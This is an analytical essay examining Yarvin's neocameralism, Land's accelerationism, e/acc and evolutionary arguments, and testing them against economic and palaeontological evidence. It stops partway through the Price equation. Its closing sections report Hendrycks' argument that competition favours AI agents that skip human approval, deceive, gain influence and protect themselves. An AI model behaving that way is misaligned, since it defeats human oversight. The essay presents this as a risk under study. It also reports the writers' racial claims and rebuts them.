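Yarvin's first concern was violence, which he treated as an engineering problem instead of a moral one, according to emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025). He thought people fight when it is unclear who controls what. His solution, formalism, is to find out who really holds power and give them legal title to it, so that nobody has anything left to fight over. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he calls the US government "Washcorp", a corporation that owns its territory because its army controls it and that collects taxes as rent.

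He named the resulting system neocameralism, after the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia. In Unqualified Reservations' *Against political freedom* (2007), he defines a state as "a business which owns a country". Shareholders elect a board, the board hires and fires the managers, and the residents are customers. This is a clever answer to Hoppe's caretaker problem. The price of a share depends on expected future profits, so a chief executive who plundered the country would immediately make its owners poorer.

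In *Patchwork*, Yarvin imagines tens or hundreds of thousands of corporate mini-countries replacing existing governments as those governments "are smashed", so his plan begins with a political breakdown. The mini-countries would compete for residents, who could leave but not vote. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, Yarvin relies entirely on exit (leaving) rather than voice (complaining or voting).

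Carson, an anarchist critic who quotes the plan, objects that people without capital would be free only to choose which lord ruled them. Leaving costs money, and another country has to let you in. A state could therefore overcharge or mistreat its residents up to the point where moving became worthwhile, and those least able to move would fare worst.

The shareholders could also struggle to control their chief executive. An ordinary company's owners can call on courts and police if the chief executive ignores them, but a sovereign company has no court above it, and its chief executive commands the army. Yarvin proposes cryptographic locks, so that weapons work only with codes the shareholders control. Anomaly UK's *Checked Power* (2016), a sympathetic blog post, accepts that the system needs such locks but doubts that they are practical, and falls back on something like a family-owned monarchy.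 According to a reader's comment on the Substack vincentl3, the computer scientist Nick Szabo objected early on that sovereign rulers would have quite different incentives from company managers.

Frederick is also not an ideal model for opponents of the Enlightenment. In *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, the philosopher Hui (2017) points out that the king sheltered Voltaire and rejected the divine right of kings, which Yarvin defends. Hui borrows Hegel's term "unhappy consciousness" for people who feel a contradiction but cannot resolve it by thinking. In his view, neoreactionaries want the commercial and scientific results of the Enlightenment without its politics, which they blame for the West's loss of its old privileges.

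### Peter Thiel on democracy and catastrophe

Land treats a 2009 essay by Peter Thiel as a milestone. Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He advised libertarians to escape politics through cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea (seasteading). He also invested in some of these ideas, including through Yarvin's company Tlon, which makes Urbit, a network of personal servers. In *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, Smith and Burrows (2021) interpret Urbit as an attempt to build exit into software, but acknowledge that Urbit and seasteading may never succeed.

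Thiel wrote more about catastrophe in an earlier essay, *The Straussian Moment*, written for a conference in 2004. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) examines it at length. Thiel argued that the Enlightenment had secured peace by setting aside questions about religion and human nature, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed this approach had failed. He thought self-preservation now forced the West "to think strange new thoughts". He considered the Nazi legal theorist Carl Schmitt's view that politics always requires an enemy, and concluded that if Schmitt was right, the West must lose either the war or its identity. Thiel seems to have preferred a middle course, in which governments secretly do what survival requires.

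Palantir, founded the year before the conference, later sold counterterrorism software to intelligence agencies. So the attacks redirected some invention, but through the emergency mechanism rather than through breakdown.

### Land's four regimes

At the end of the third essay, Land offers a guide to the "main sequence" of modern political regimes.

| Regime | Typical growth | Voice / exit | How it gives way |
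|---|---|---|---|
| Communist tyranny | About 0% | Low / low | It rediscovers markets once the economy hits bottom |
| Authoritarian capitalism | 5–10% | Low / high | The Cathedral pressures it to democratise |
| Social democracy | 0–3% | High / high | It can't put off its problems any longer |
| "Zombie apocalypse" | Not applicable | High / high | Unknown |

Land is joking in places, as when he describes voice in the last regime as mostly useless screaming and says that exit requires fuel, ammunition and dried food. But much of his argument depends on the growth rates, and he gives no source for them.

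Land's growth figures don't separate the effect of a regime from the effect of starting out poor. A poor country can grow very fast by copying existing machines and methods, while a rich one has to wait for new inventions. Japan grew by nearly 10% a year between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s under a democratic constitution. The Soviet economy also grew quickly in the 1950s, so Land's figure of about 0% fits only its later stagnation. In Zaire, people became poorer under Mobutu's capitalist dictatorship.

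The transitions are somewhat better examples. China turned to markets after the disasters of Mao's rule, although the Communist Party stayed in charge. South Korea and Taiwan began to democratise in 1987 after decades of authoritarian growth, but much of the pressure for change came from their own citizens. TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, was founded that year, and both countries later became centres of advanced technology.

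Land's prediction of collapse depends on the third transition, for which there is little evidence. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, 1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Greece suffered a depression, but its state survived and it continued to hold elections. Venezuela fits Land's account better, because voters chose a free-spending populist in 1998 and the economy later shrank by about three quarters. But its rulers had largely dismantled democracy before the worst losses, and no burst of technological progress followed.

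An essay in Compact makes a more general criticism, that accelerationists assume history has a destination when people may go on indefinitely without reaching one. Democracies are rather good at avoiding such an end point, and a country that postpones its problems for long enough may outgrow some of them.

### What Land expects after a breakdown

Near the end of the series, Land describes modern growth as an S-curve. Science and commerce produce the rise, and then growth flattens as interest groups learn to capture the proceeds through politics. He sees three broad prospects, which he says can overlap.

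In Land's first scenario, Modernity 2.0, a new centre, probably China, takes over modernisation from the West. He considers this "by far the most encouraging and plausible scenario". The second, Postmodernity, is a new dark age in which the West's decay has spread so widely that the whole world collapses, and population again presses against the food supply. The third is a Western Renaissance, for which "comprehensive crisis and disintegration offers the best odds". Land says that the harder the reboot, the better. The West would have to replace representative democracy, cut government to its core functions, return to gold and silver money, and abolish central banks. He expects none of these changes "short of an existential civilizational cataclysm".

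Land gives catastrophe a limited role. He thinks modernisation will most likely continue in Asia whether or not the West collapses. Catastrophe matters only for the West's chance of taking part, and he thinks a Western Renaissance would most realistically be secondary to China's rise. He doesn't explain what would make a Western collapse lead to a renaissance instead of a dark age.

Land also weakens the case for collapse when he says the West must reverse almost everything it has done for over a century, "excepting only scientific, technological, and business innovation". If innovation is the one thing that has gone well under democracy, democracy can't have slowed it much. Elsewhere in the series he accuses democratic politicians of holding technology back, but he never reconciles the two claims.

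### Order or acceleration

Yarvin wants the end of democracy to bring order, while Land wants it to free technology from restraint. The archive of *Unqualified Reservations*, the blog Yarvin wrote as Moldbug, describes neoreaction as a search for "secure, responsible, and effective government". Emptywheel quotes a passage in which he ranks poverty and global warming as basically insignificant next to organised violence. In his last essay, Land looks forward to a "bionic horizon", at which a population becomes indistinguishable from its technology, and imagines small groups rewriting their own genes until they become a new species. Hui concludes that Land is using the neoreactionaries to advance this programme.

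The two aims could easily conflict. A company that earns rent from a clean and quiet country might refuse to host a technology that could put half its residents out of work, or give some of them the means to overthrow it. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2006) models this choice, with rulers blocking new technology when they face little political competition but still fear losing power. The paper cites the Russian and Austro-Hungarian elites who resisted industrialisation in the nineteenth century. Rulers who feel completely secure have less reason to block anything, so Yarvin's state might leave technology alone if his weapon locks worked. New rulers seem least likely to do so in the years after a collapse, when they are weak and frightened.

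The two writers also disagree about what is wrong with democracy. Land thinks voters get what they ask for, and that this ruins the country. In a 2025 interview quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Yarvin says democracy is "very weak" because policies such as mass immigration persist despite strong majorities against them.

### The racial claims

Both men make racial claims, and Land devotes much of the series to them. He calls belief in substantial human equality worse than superstition and presents intelligence as the most troublesome of the differences between people. He also suggests heredity may help explain why East Asian cities are safe. In a footnote to his four regimes, he says the growth rates assume a "moderately competent population". Yarvin has endorsed arguments that black people are innately less intelligent and written that some races are better suited to slavery than others, though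 he denies supporting slavery. Both reject white nationalism. Land thinks it leads nowhere and considers racial purity trivial compared with genetic engineering.

The sociologist Roger Burrows describes Land's views as eugenicist. Geneticists reject the biology behind such views. The American Society of Human Genetics stated in 2018 that humans can't be divided into biologically distinct subcategories, and most human genetic variation lies within populations, not between them. A gap in average test scores doesn't show what caused it. In many countries average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

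Heredity also does not explain the growth rates in Land's table well. North and South Koreans have a common ancestry and shared a history until 1945, but their incomes now differ enormously. China's economy took off within a few years of Mao's death, with the same population. Hui thinks merely denouncing the neoreactionaries as racists is too simple, though he adds that most of them probably are. He also finds their admiration for Asia shallow, because Land looks at Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore from a distance and imagines that their people have all agreed to give up politics for productivity.

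### Does democracy slow growth?

Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson tested the economic claim in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often democratise during a slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The economists therefore controlled for each country's permanent characteristics, worldwide shocks in each year, and the country's GDP over the previous four years. They found that becoming a democracy raises GDP per head by about 20% over 25 years.

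They found similar results using regional waves of democratisation, such as the one in Eastern Europe around 1990. Such waves push a country toward democracy for reasons that have little to do with its own economy, which helps answer Land's point that wealth comes first. A gain of 20% over 25 years adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, but Land predicted a loss.

Other studies are less favourable to democracy. Robert Barro's *Democracy and Growth* (1996) covered about 100 countries and found that democracy had a weakly negative effect on growth overall. However, Barro compared countries with similar levels of schooling, and Acemoglu and his colleagues think that better schooling is one of the ways democracy raises growth. *Democracy and Economic Growth* (2008), by Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu, combined 483 estimates from 84 studies and found no direct effect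 on growth, but positive indirect effects through schooling, lower inflation and political stability.

Neoreactionaries prefer to cite Singapore and China. Singapore's economy grew by more than 8% a year between 1966 and 1990, and China's by over 9% a year for four decades after 1978. Whatever the average across countries, these cases show that a country can grow extremely fast without free elections, but not that it invents faster. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young calculated that total factor productivity in Singapore had risen by only 0.2% a year, because nearly all the growth came from more workers, more education and more investment. Chang-Tai Hsieh later used wages and returns on capital to argue for a figure about two percentage points higher, so the estimate remains unsettled. China's official growth rate has since fallen to around 5%, as one would expect when a country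 has less left to copy.

Some autocracies, unlike Singapore, went badly wrong. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) reported that when national leaders died in office of natural causes or accidents, economic growth changed mainly in autocracies. Yarvin is therefore right that a powerful chief executive makes a difference, but it can be for the worse. Autocrats are also freer to exaggerate their country's growth. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official figures with the brightness of countries at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35%.

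All these studies measure income. *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (2017), by Yanyan Gao and colleagues, instead compared patents in 156 countries between 1964 and 2010, and found that democratisation had no direct positive effect on innovation. This undercuts the view that freedom automatically produces inventions, but it doesn't show that democracy does serious harm, as Land's argument requires. Israel and South Korea, both democracies, spend a larger share of their income on research than any other countries, which suggests that voters don't always refuse to pay for the future.

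### Can voters reverse course?

Voters can shrink the state, contrary to Land's claim. Elected Swedish governments cut public spending from around two thirds of GDP in 1993 to about half two decades later. A severe banking crisis in the early 1990s helped persuade people that the cuts were necessary. An accelerationist could fairly count this as a crisis removing an obstacle, but it didn't require a change of regime.

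Recent cuts in the United States show that even a deliberate and fairly mild attack on the administrative state can hit the sources of new technology as well as the restraints on it. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, while total federal spending rose. Some of the cuts fell on the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which fund a great deal of basic research. Yarvin himself criticised the government's handling of these agencies.

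### What has followed collapsed states

The case for breakdown has one serious academic defender, the economist Mancur Olson, whom Land cites. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that stable societies gradually accumulate cartels, unions and lobbies that protect their members at everyone else's expense. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation removed these groups in Germany and Japan, and Olson thought this helped explain why both countries grew so fast after 1945. But both could also grow by rebuilding ruined economies and copying American technology. They recovered under the supervision of powerful foreign states, and West Germany and Japan became democracies with large welfare systems, the kind of regime Land expects to fail.

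Nobody supervised the Soviet Union's collapse in this way. Of its fifteen successor states, the three Baltic countries became prosperous democracies. Most of the others had weak or authoritarian governments, and Tajikistan had a civil war. Russia is close to the test case proposed earlier for Land's theory, a government that fails while its workshops and universities survive. Its economic output fell by roughly 40% in the 1990s, and more than half of its research workforce left. Technological progress did not speed up once the state's restraints were gone, because the scientists had lost the institution that paid them.

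Somalia is a better example for accelerationists. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), Peter Leeson compared the last years before the government fell in 1991 with 2000 to 2005, and found that 14 of 18 development measures had improved. Private telephone companies did especially well without regulators. But the old regime had been exceptionally predatory, so almost anything might have been an improvement, and the telephone companies were importing equipment invented by firms in functioning states.

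In *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (1996), Alberto Alesina and colleagues examined 113 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found significantly slower growth where governments were more likely to collapse. Their definition of collapse includes changes of government much milder than the end of a state, so the study is probably weak evidence about total breakdown.

Under the break-even formula, a renaissance that raised a country's growth by one percentage point would take 51 years to return it to its old path after a loss of 40%. On Land's figures, a social democracy growing at 2% might turn into an authoritarian capitalist state growing at 7%, and would catch up in about ten years. But the 7% comes from countries that were copying richer ones. A fallen rich country could grow that fast while it repaired the damage, but would then have to rely on new inventions.

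### Influence in 2025 and 2026

Yarvin's contacts with powerful people are well documented. Thiel and Marc Andreessen invested in his company, and JD Vance cited him by name before becoming vice president. In January 2025 Yarvin attended an inaugural gala as what Politico described as an informal guest of honour. He says he gave staffing recommendations to Michael Anton, a senior State Department official. In February 2026 he and Land met for the first time, in San Francisco.

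These contacts are stronger evidence of Yarvin's access than of agreement with his ideas. An adviser to Vance told CNN that Vance and Yarvin had met "like once". Thiel told The Atlantic in 2023 that he didn't think Yarvin's ideas would work, and Andreessen has said that one can read Yarvin without becoming a monarchist.

Most claims of Yarvin's influence concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut spending and staff. It resembled Yarvin's old proposal to "retire all government employees". In The Washington Post, two DOGE advisers called him an intellectual beacon, which is direct evidence that some insiders admired him but doesn't show that he caused the cuts. American conservatives had wanted a smaller civil service for decades. The historian Joshua Tait thinks DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, though he holds Yarvin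 partly responsible for supplying a justification. But the political philosopher Danielle Allen considers DOGE clearly based on Yarvin's work.

What happened was far from neocameralism. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* argues that Yarvin warned against populist strongmen early on and later backed one. *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America* (Kofman, 2025) reports that Yarvin himself dismissed Trump's actions as a "vibes coup" and expected a backlash unless a full autocratic takeover followed. Democrats swept the November 2026 midterm elections, which fits his forecast, although a president's party usually loses seats at midterms.

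Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, warns against paying too much attention to what the technology right says. He locates an emerging "technofascism" chiefly in the software that companies such as Palantir supply for surveillance, detention and war. Governments of both parties built much of this machinery before the current political cycle. After the midterms, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, began describing himself as a lifelong Democrat and his products as progressive, which suggests that the business doesn't depend on any one doctrine.

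Toscano also argues that technology companies profit from talk of danger, whether about migrants, war with China or AI itself. Their warnings may well frighten governments and investors into paying for new technology, so the money could arrive without any catastrophe.

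## Natural selection and mass extinction

Land's case against democracy depends on how voters and politicians behave. He also argues more generally, from evolution, that only harsh selection creates anything worth having. If he is right, this argument supplies the link between harsher selection and faster progress that is missing from the competition mechanism.

### Land's "Hell-Baked"

In *Hell-Baked*, a 2015 post on his blog Xenosystems, Land accepts the label of Social Darwinist, which most people use as an insult, and takes it to mean that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". He argues that humans are inside evolution and so have no standard, moral or otherwise, from outside it. Complex traits exist because creatures that lacked them died or failed to breed, and Land concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell".

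A population with more food and space than it needs temporarily escapes the culling that Thomas Malthus thought scarcity must bring. Land calls this Malthusian relaxation. He considers it the only mercy there is, but he also thinks it reverses whatever selection has produced. He treats this as a law that applies to cells, people, cultures and institutions.

Land gives an example in an earlier post, *IQ Shredders* (2014), where he argues that cities like Singapore attract clever people and keep them too busy to have many children, so the cities use up the talent they depend on. First Things' *A Primer on Neo-Reaction* quotes the remedy he entertains, to "convert the human species into auto-intelligenic robotized capital" before the talent runs out, and notes that he acknowledges this is antihuman. The post presents AI as a way out of a slow biological catastrophe, but there is little sign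 of the catastrophe. IQ scores rose in the twentieth century while cities grew and birth rates fell, so any genetic decline was too small to stop the rise.

### From "selection made this" to "more selection is better"

The accelerationist argument is partly sound. Natural selection produced eyes and brains, and traits decay when selection stops maintaining them, as in cave fish that have lost their sight. The geneticist Michael Lynch estimated in 2010 that new mutations would lower human fitness by at least 1% per generation if selection did not remove them. He expected a substantial decline in fitness in industrialised societies over the next few centuries.

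But Land's law also covers institutions and cultures, where it fails badly. In 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five now. This decline is the largest Malthusian relaxation in human history, and technology advanced faster during it than ever before. Land could reply that selection moved from people to firms. That is probably true, but it means selection can drive technology without killing anyone, since an engineer whose firm goes bankrupt can work for a competitor.

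The inference from origins to value doesn't hold either. Human standards evolved, as did the ability to do arithmetic, but nobody checks a sum by asking which answer helped our ancestors survive. People can likewise judge that a cruel process produced something good and still not want to repeat it. Triple Ampersand (2025) published an essay on Land that objects to treating what is inevitable as justified, so that "whatever wins is true because it wins". The essay argues for institutions that allow appeal and repair, so people can correct a course even when nobody is in charge of it.

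Even if some selection is necessary for progress, it doesn't follow that a society would progress faster with more of it than it has today. Too much could be harmful, just as a flood kills plants even though they need water.

Natural selection favors traits that leave the most descendants, and these need not include intelligence or even complexity. *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, starts life as a swimming larva, then enters a crab and grows into a mass of threads without limbs or a gut. Cancer develops through natural selection among the cells of a body. Bacteria have remained much simpler than plants and animals despite more than three billion years of strong selection.

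### Would the winner value intelligence?

Land replies to this last objection that, in the long run, competition favours minds that want to become more intelligent, so the more intelligent minds are also the ones better able to survive. His view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, devote itself to making paperclips.

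In *Against Orthogonality* (2013), Land starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's work on AI drives. Omohundro had argued that a machine with nearly any goal would try to improve and protect itself and acquire resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Land claims that such drives are the only real purposes. He says nature has never produced a final goal except by the overgrowth of a useful means. He adds that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that aims at anything else.

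The claim about nature is plausible as history, but it weakens his argument. People came to want sex because it led to children, and now many of them use contraception. A desire that began as a means can become an end and work against its original purpose, so its origin doesn't determine its later goal.

The claim about competition does not account for a clever paperclip maker, which would see that it could make far more paperclips after taking over the galaxy than before. It would therefore improve itself, gather resources and defeat its rivals first, just as Land's ideal intelligence would. Competition would eliminate a machine that stopped early to make paperclips, but it would not favor a machine that loved thinking for its own sake over a patient paperclip maker, because the two would behave differently only after the competition had ended.

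Land's *Will-to-Think* (2014) imagines a pill that would make you vastly more intelligent but might change your values in ways you can't foresee. Land thinks that refusing it means trusting something above intelligence, which he considers self-defeating, since you would need intelligence to decide what to trust. He also thinks that those who refuse will lose to those who accept. He has a point that careful thought often changes what people value, and that most of us prefer the values we hold after thinking. But there are other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first working out which changes of value would be improvements.

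Bostrom's thesis removes Land's assurance that the winner of a harsh enough contest would be worth the losses. It doesn't make a singularity less likely, because a machine devoted to making paperclips could still be superintelligent.

### Effective accelerationism and the physics of life

The founders of e/acc also believe that selection has a direction, but they base this belief on thermodynamics. The best known of them is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and posted under the name Based Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and the pseudonymous bayeslord argue that the universe favours forms of matter that better capture usable energy and turn it into heat. In their view, life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and markets select for firms and technologies that do it better still. They urge people to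 follow this "will of the universe". Verdon hopes civilisation will climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

Their main source is the physicist Jeremy England. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England considered something that makes copies of itself at rate g and whose copies fall back into their ingredients at rate δ. He showed that each act of copying must produce a minimum amount of entropy, counting both the copy and its surroundings:

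ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ),

in units of Boltzmann's constant. If copying is a million times faster than falling apart, the minimum is about 14 units. If it is a billion times faster, the minimum is about 21. So faster growth does have a price in waste heat, and England estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the least heat that physics allows.

England's inequality sets a minimum on the entropy a replicator must produce, but it doesn't imply that a replicator gains anything by producing more. Where food is scarce, one that uses less energy will usually do better. England later argued that matter driven by an outside source of energy can, under some conditions, settle into shapes that absorb energy well. But in a 2021 experiment he ran with several colleagues, small robots that flapped their arms and bumped into one another tended to settle into the patterns that jostled them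 least.

Energy use is also a poor measure of intelligence. A forest fire releases energy much faster than the forest did, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. From the 1940s to the 2000s, the number of calculations a computer could do with a given amount of energy doubled roughly every year and a half. This improvement came from wasting less energy, though e/acc can still welcome it because total energy use can rise even as each calculation uses less.

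Even if the universe tended to produce entropy, that would not be a reason to produce more. The tendency would continue whatever people did, and they would still have to decide what they wanted. Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so following their principle could mean accepting a future without humans.

### Growth as the cure for catastrophe

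A catastrophe is a step backward by e/acc's own measure, because it destroys people and machines that capture energy. The movement seldom claims otherwise. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen writes, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution," and borrows from Land the idea of a techno-capital machine. But he means competition between companies to offer better products, and he doesn't call for a war or a plague to intensify it.

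Andreessen treats catastrophe as a result of stagnation rather than a driver of progress. He says that societies must grow or die, and that stagnation leads to infighting, collapse and death. He presents technology as the remedy, citing the Green Revolution as a response to starvation and vaccines as a response to pandemics. He also argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

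These examples could suggest that problems prompt people to find solutions, which is the mechanism of need. But Andreessen's main causal claim is that growth prevents catastrophe, which is compatible with catastrophe slowing growth. If it does, a disaster would be doubly harmful, because it would also leave a society less able to survive the next one. Growth also creates dangers, such as engineered viruses, which weakens Andreessen's claim. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc for this reason, as a variant that favours defensive technologies.

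Of the accelerationists considered so far, only Land needs the biological argument to work. Biologists have studied how catastrophes affect selection.

### What a catastrophe does to selection

Traits that have served a lineage well for millions of years can stop mattering in a mass extinction. *Background and Mass Extinctions* (1986), by the palaeontologist David Jablonski, examined fossil clams and snails from the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of North America. In normal times, lineages lasted longer if they had many species, widespread species or larvae that could drift far and feed at sea. None of these traits helped at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact helped wipe out about three quarters of all species. Lineages were more likely to survive that extinction if they were spread over a large area as a whole, however narrow the range of each species.

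A catastrophe can also make selection less effective by shrinking a population, because chance has more effect on which genes spread in a small population. As a rough rule, selection can remove a harmful mutation only if it lowers fitness by more than 1/(2N), where N is the effective number of breeding individuals. The last woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago. In *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* (2017), Rebekah Rogers and Montgomery Slatkin compared the genome of one of these mammoths with that of a much older mainland mammoth. The effective population was about 13,000 on the mainland and about 300 on the island. By this rule, selection on the mainland could remove mutations that lowered fitness by as little as 0.004%, while on the island mutations that lowered it by less than about 0.17% could spread by chance.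 The island mammoth had accumulated many more damaged genes than the mainland one.

The mammoths suffered hardship and decayed genetically at the same time, which Land's law doesn't allow for. The same reasoning probably applies to inventions. If a disaster destroys all but five of a hundred workshops, those five may have survived more because of their location than because of their methods.

### Killing virtual robots

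The most direct evidence that extinctions can speed up evolution comes from a computer simulation. In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* (2015), Joel Lehman and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks that controlled a pair of simulated legs. The program mutated the networks and sorted the resulting robots into niches by behavior, so that many ways of moving could coexist, including ones useless for walking. After hundreds of generations, the researchers emptied 90% of the niches at random, let evolution refill them, and repeated the cycle.

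The lineages that survived several extinctions were unusually evolvable, meaning their mutated offspring were more likely to behave in new ways. Runs with extinctions also produced better walkers than runs without them. Lehman and Miikkulainen also found increased evolvability in a simpler, more abstract model.

This result comes from comparing the same process with and without the shock, which is hard to do with history. The explanation is also plausible. Random killing doesn't favor good walkers, but it leaves empty niches, and a lineage whose offspring vary a lot can fill many of them quickly. Once it has spread widely, it is more likely to have a survivor somewhere after the next extinction than a lineage that is very good at one thing.

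The simulation left out most of what makes real catastrophes damaging, though. The computer kept running, so mutation and copying still worked. No robot depended on another, whereas a chip factory needs lenses, pure chemicals and steady electricity from other firms, and can't resume work just because it survived. The benefit also depended on repeated extinctions, with time to recover between them. Because the killing was random, the experiment doesn't support Land's idea that harsh judgement of the unfit is what creates value. A research funder could get some of the same benefit by periodically closing programmes and giving the money to newcomers.

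### What followed real extinctions

Palaeontologists have long given a similar account of real life, in which mass extinctions make room for bursts of new species. Jennifer Hoyal Cuthill, Nicholas Guttenberg and Graham Budd tested this account in *Impacts of speciation and extinction measured by an evolutionary decay clock* (2020), using 1,273,254 fossil records covering 171,231 species from roughly the last 540 million years. A machine-learning program placed species that had lived at the same time close together, which let the researchers measure how sharply the mix of species changed from one period to the next, and whether the change came from species disappearing or new ones appearing.

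The researchers found that the most disrupted 5% of periods included twelve mass extinctions, fifteen mass radiations (bursts of new species) and only two events that combined both. The largest extinctions and the most comparable radiations were usually far apart in time. The Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record, came nearly 300 million years before the end-Permian extinction, the worst on record. The researchers concluded that such pairs had no direct causal link. They also found that radiations drive out older species, which they called "destructive creation", reversing Schumpeter's phrase. If technology works the same way, new inventions displace old industries without a disaster first.

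The study is strong evidence against a general rule, but not against every case. Extinctions could still have delayed effects. James Kirchner and Anne Weil reported in *Delayed biological recovery from extinctions throughout the fossil record* (2000) that the appearance of new groups peaked about 10 million years after extinctions. Firms can fill a gap in the market much faster than animals can evolve, so we can learn little about economies from the figure. But the delay shows that empty niches don't fill automatically, and that a catastrophe can destroy the sources of novelty along with the competition.

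Mammals are the usual example of a delayed benefit. They had lived alongside the dinosaurs for well over 100 million years and stayed mostly small. After the asteroid struck, they grew large and diverse, and one of their descendants, humans, built computers. Humans would quite likely not exist if the asteroid had missed.

But removing the dominant animals didn't select for intelligence. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues scanned fossil skulls from the period after the impact for *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022). They found that mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because selection favored larger bodies and brains grew more slowly. Larger brains came about 10 million years later, and the researchers think this was because ecosystems had filled up again and competition had intensified.

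This partly supports Land, since competition does seem to have favoured bigger brains, but it doesn't support the claim about catastrophe. A mass extinction relaxes Malthusian pressure on the survivors, leaving them with abundant space and few rivals. The asteroid therefore reduced the competition that the mechanism depends on, and brains grew once its effects had worn off.

Hindsight also biases the example. Only an intelligent species can look back and ask whether extinctions helped produce it, so the history we know was bound to look productive. We can't observe what would have happened if the asteroid had missed. Intelligence might have evolved by another route, since some dinosaurs survived as birds and crows make tools, but it might also have evolved much later or never.

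### When competition selects machines

Some of Land's sharpest opponents agree with him about where competition leads. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection occurs wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers try many designs, build new models from old ones, and copy whatever customers want.

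Hendrycks expects pressure on companies and armies to lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI over time. A company that lets its AI act without human approval will often be faster and cheaper than one that requires it, so its rivals have to follow or lose business. Hendrycks also expects the most successful systems to be those that deceive, gain influence and protect themselves, because such behaviour helps a system to spread.

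A small advantage is enough for a trait to become dominant among AI agents. Suppose that 10% of agents skip human approval and that firms copy these agents at a 20% higher rate than the others in each round of deployment. After 20 rounds they make up 81% of all agents, although nobody chose that outcome.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes where such a process could end. He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves in minutes, which makes evolution extremely fast. Minds that spend time on music, friendship or play are outcompeted by those that only work. In another scenario, minds become more efficient by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules bought from specialists, until the economy is full of complex, intelligent activity that nobody experiences. Bostrom regards this outcome as a catastrophe, despite its extraordinary technology.

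Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the argument to human society. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, uses the name of an ancient god for competitions in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up and nobody ends up ahead. In his example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1, so the profits vanish. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. One owner who turns the filter off then earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others would also earn more by turning theirs off, but if they all do, the profits vanish again.

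Alexander says such contests have not yet consumed everything because resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have physical limits, firms have to please customers, and people can coordinate. He replies directly to Land that it makes no sense to side with a process that would destroy everything humans care about.

These writers mostly reverse the accelerationist claim, arguing that unchecked technological competition causes the catastrophe. They also give a reason to doubt that hardship speeds up research. Plentiful resources fund work with no immediate return, such as the decades of research on neural networks before they made money. A disaster that forced every firm to fight for survival would make competition harsher, and firms would probably cut that work first.

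### Who does the selecting

Selection among AI systems isn't inevitable in the way Land supposes. Fish farmers can sign an agreement that fines anyone who turns off a filter, and governments can make similar agreements about AI if they can detect cheating. Competition between states makes this harder. Bostrom thought that, under some conditions, only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could solve the problem. The singleton might be a world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could tax or forbid strategies that win by destroying what people value. Alexander similarly hopes for a superintelligence that looks after human values as a gardener looks after plants.

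A singleton could end the selection that Land relies on, but it would have nobody to correct its mistakes. It might speed technology up or freeze it, so its existence wouldn't determine whether a singularity comes.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that developers also choose which traits to select for. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by favouring tameness, and a competitive market can favour obedient AI for the same reason it favours reliable cars.

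An equation by the geneticist George Price makes it easier to compare the two views. Let z be some trait, such as a tendency to skip approval, and w the number of copies that each agent leaves. The change in the average trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

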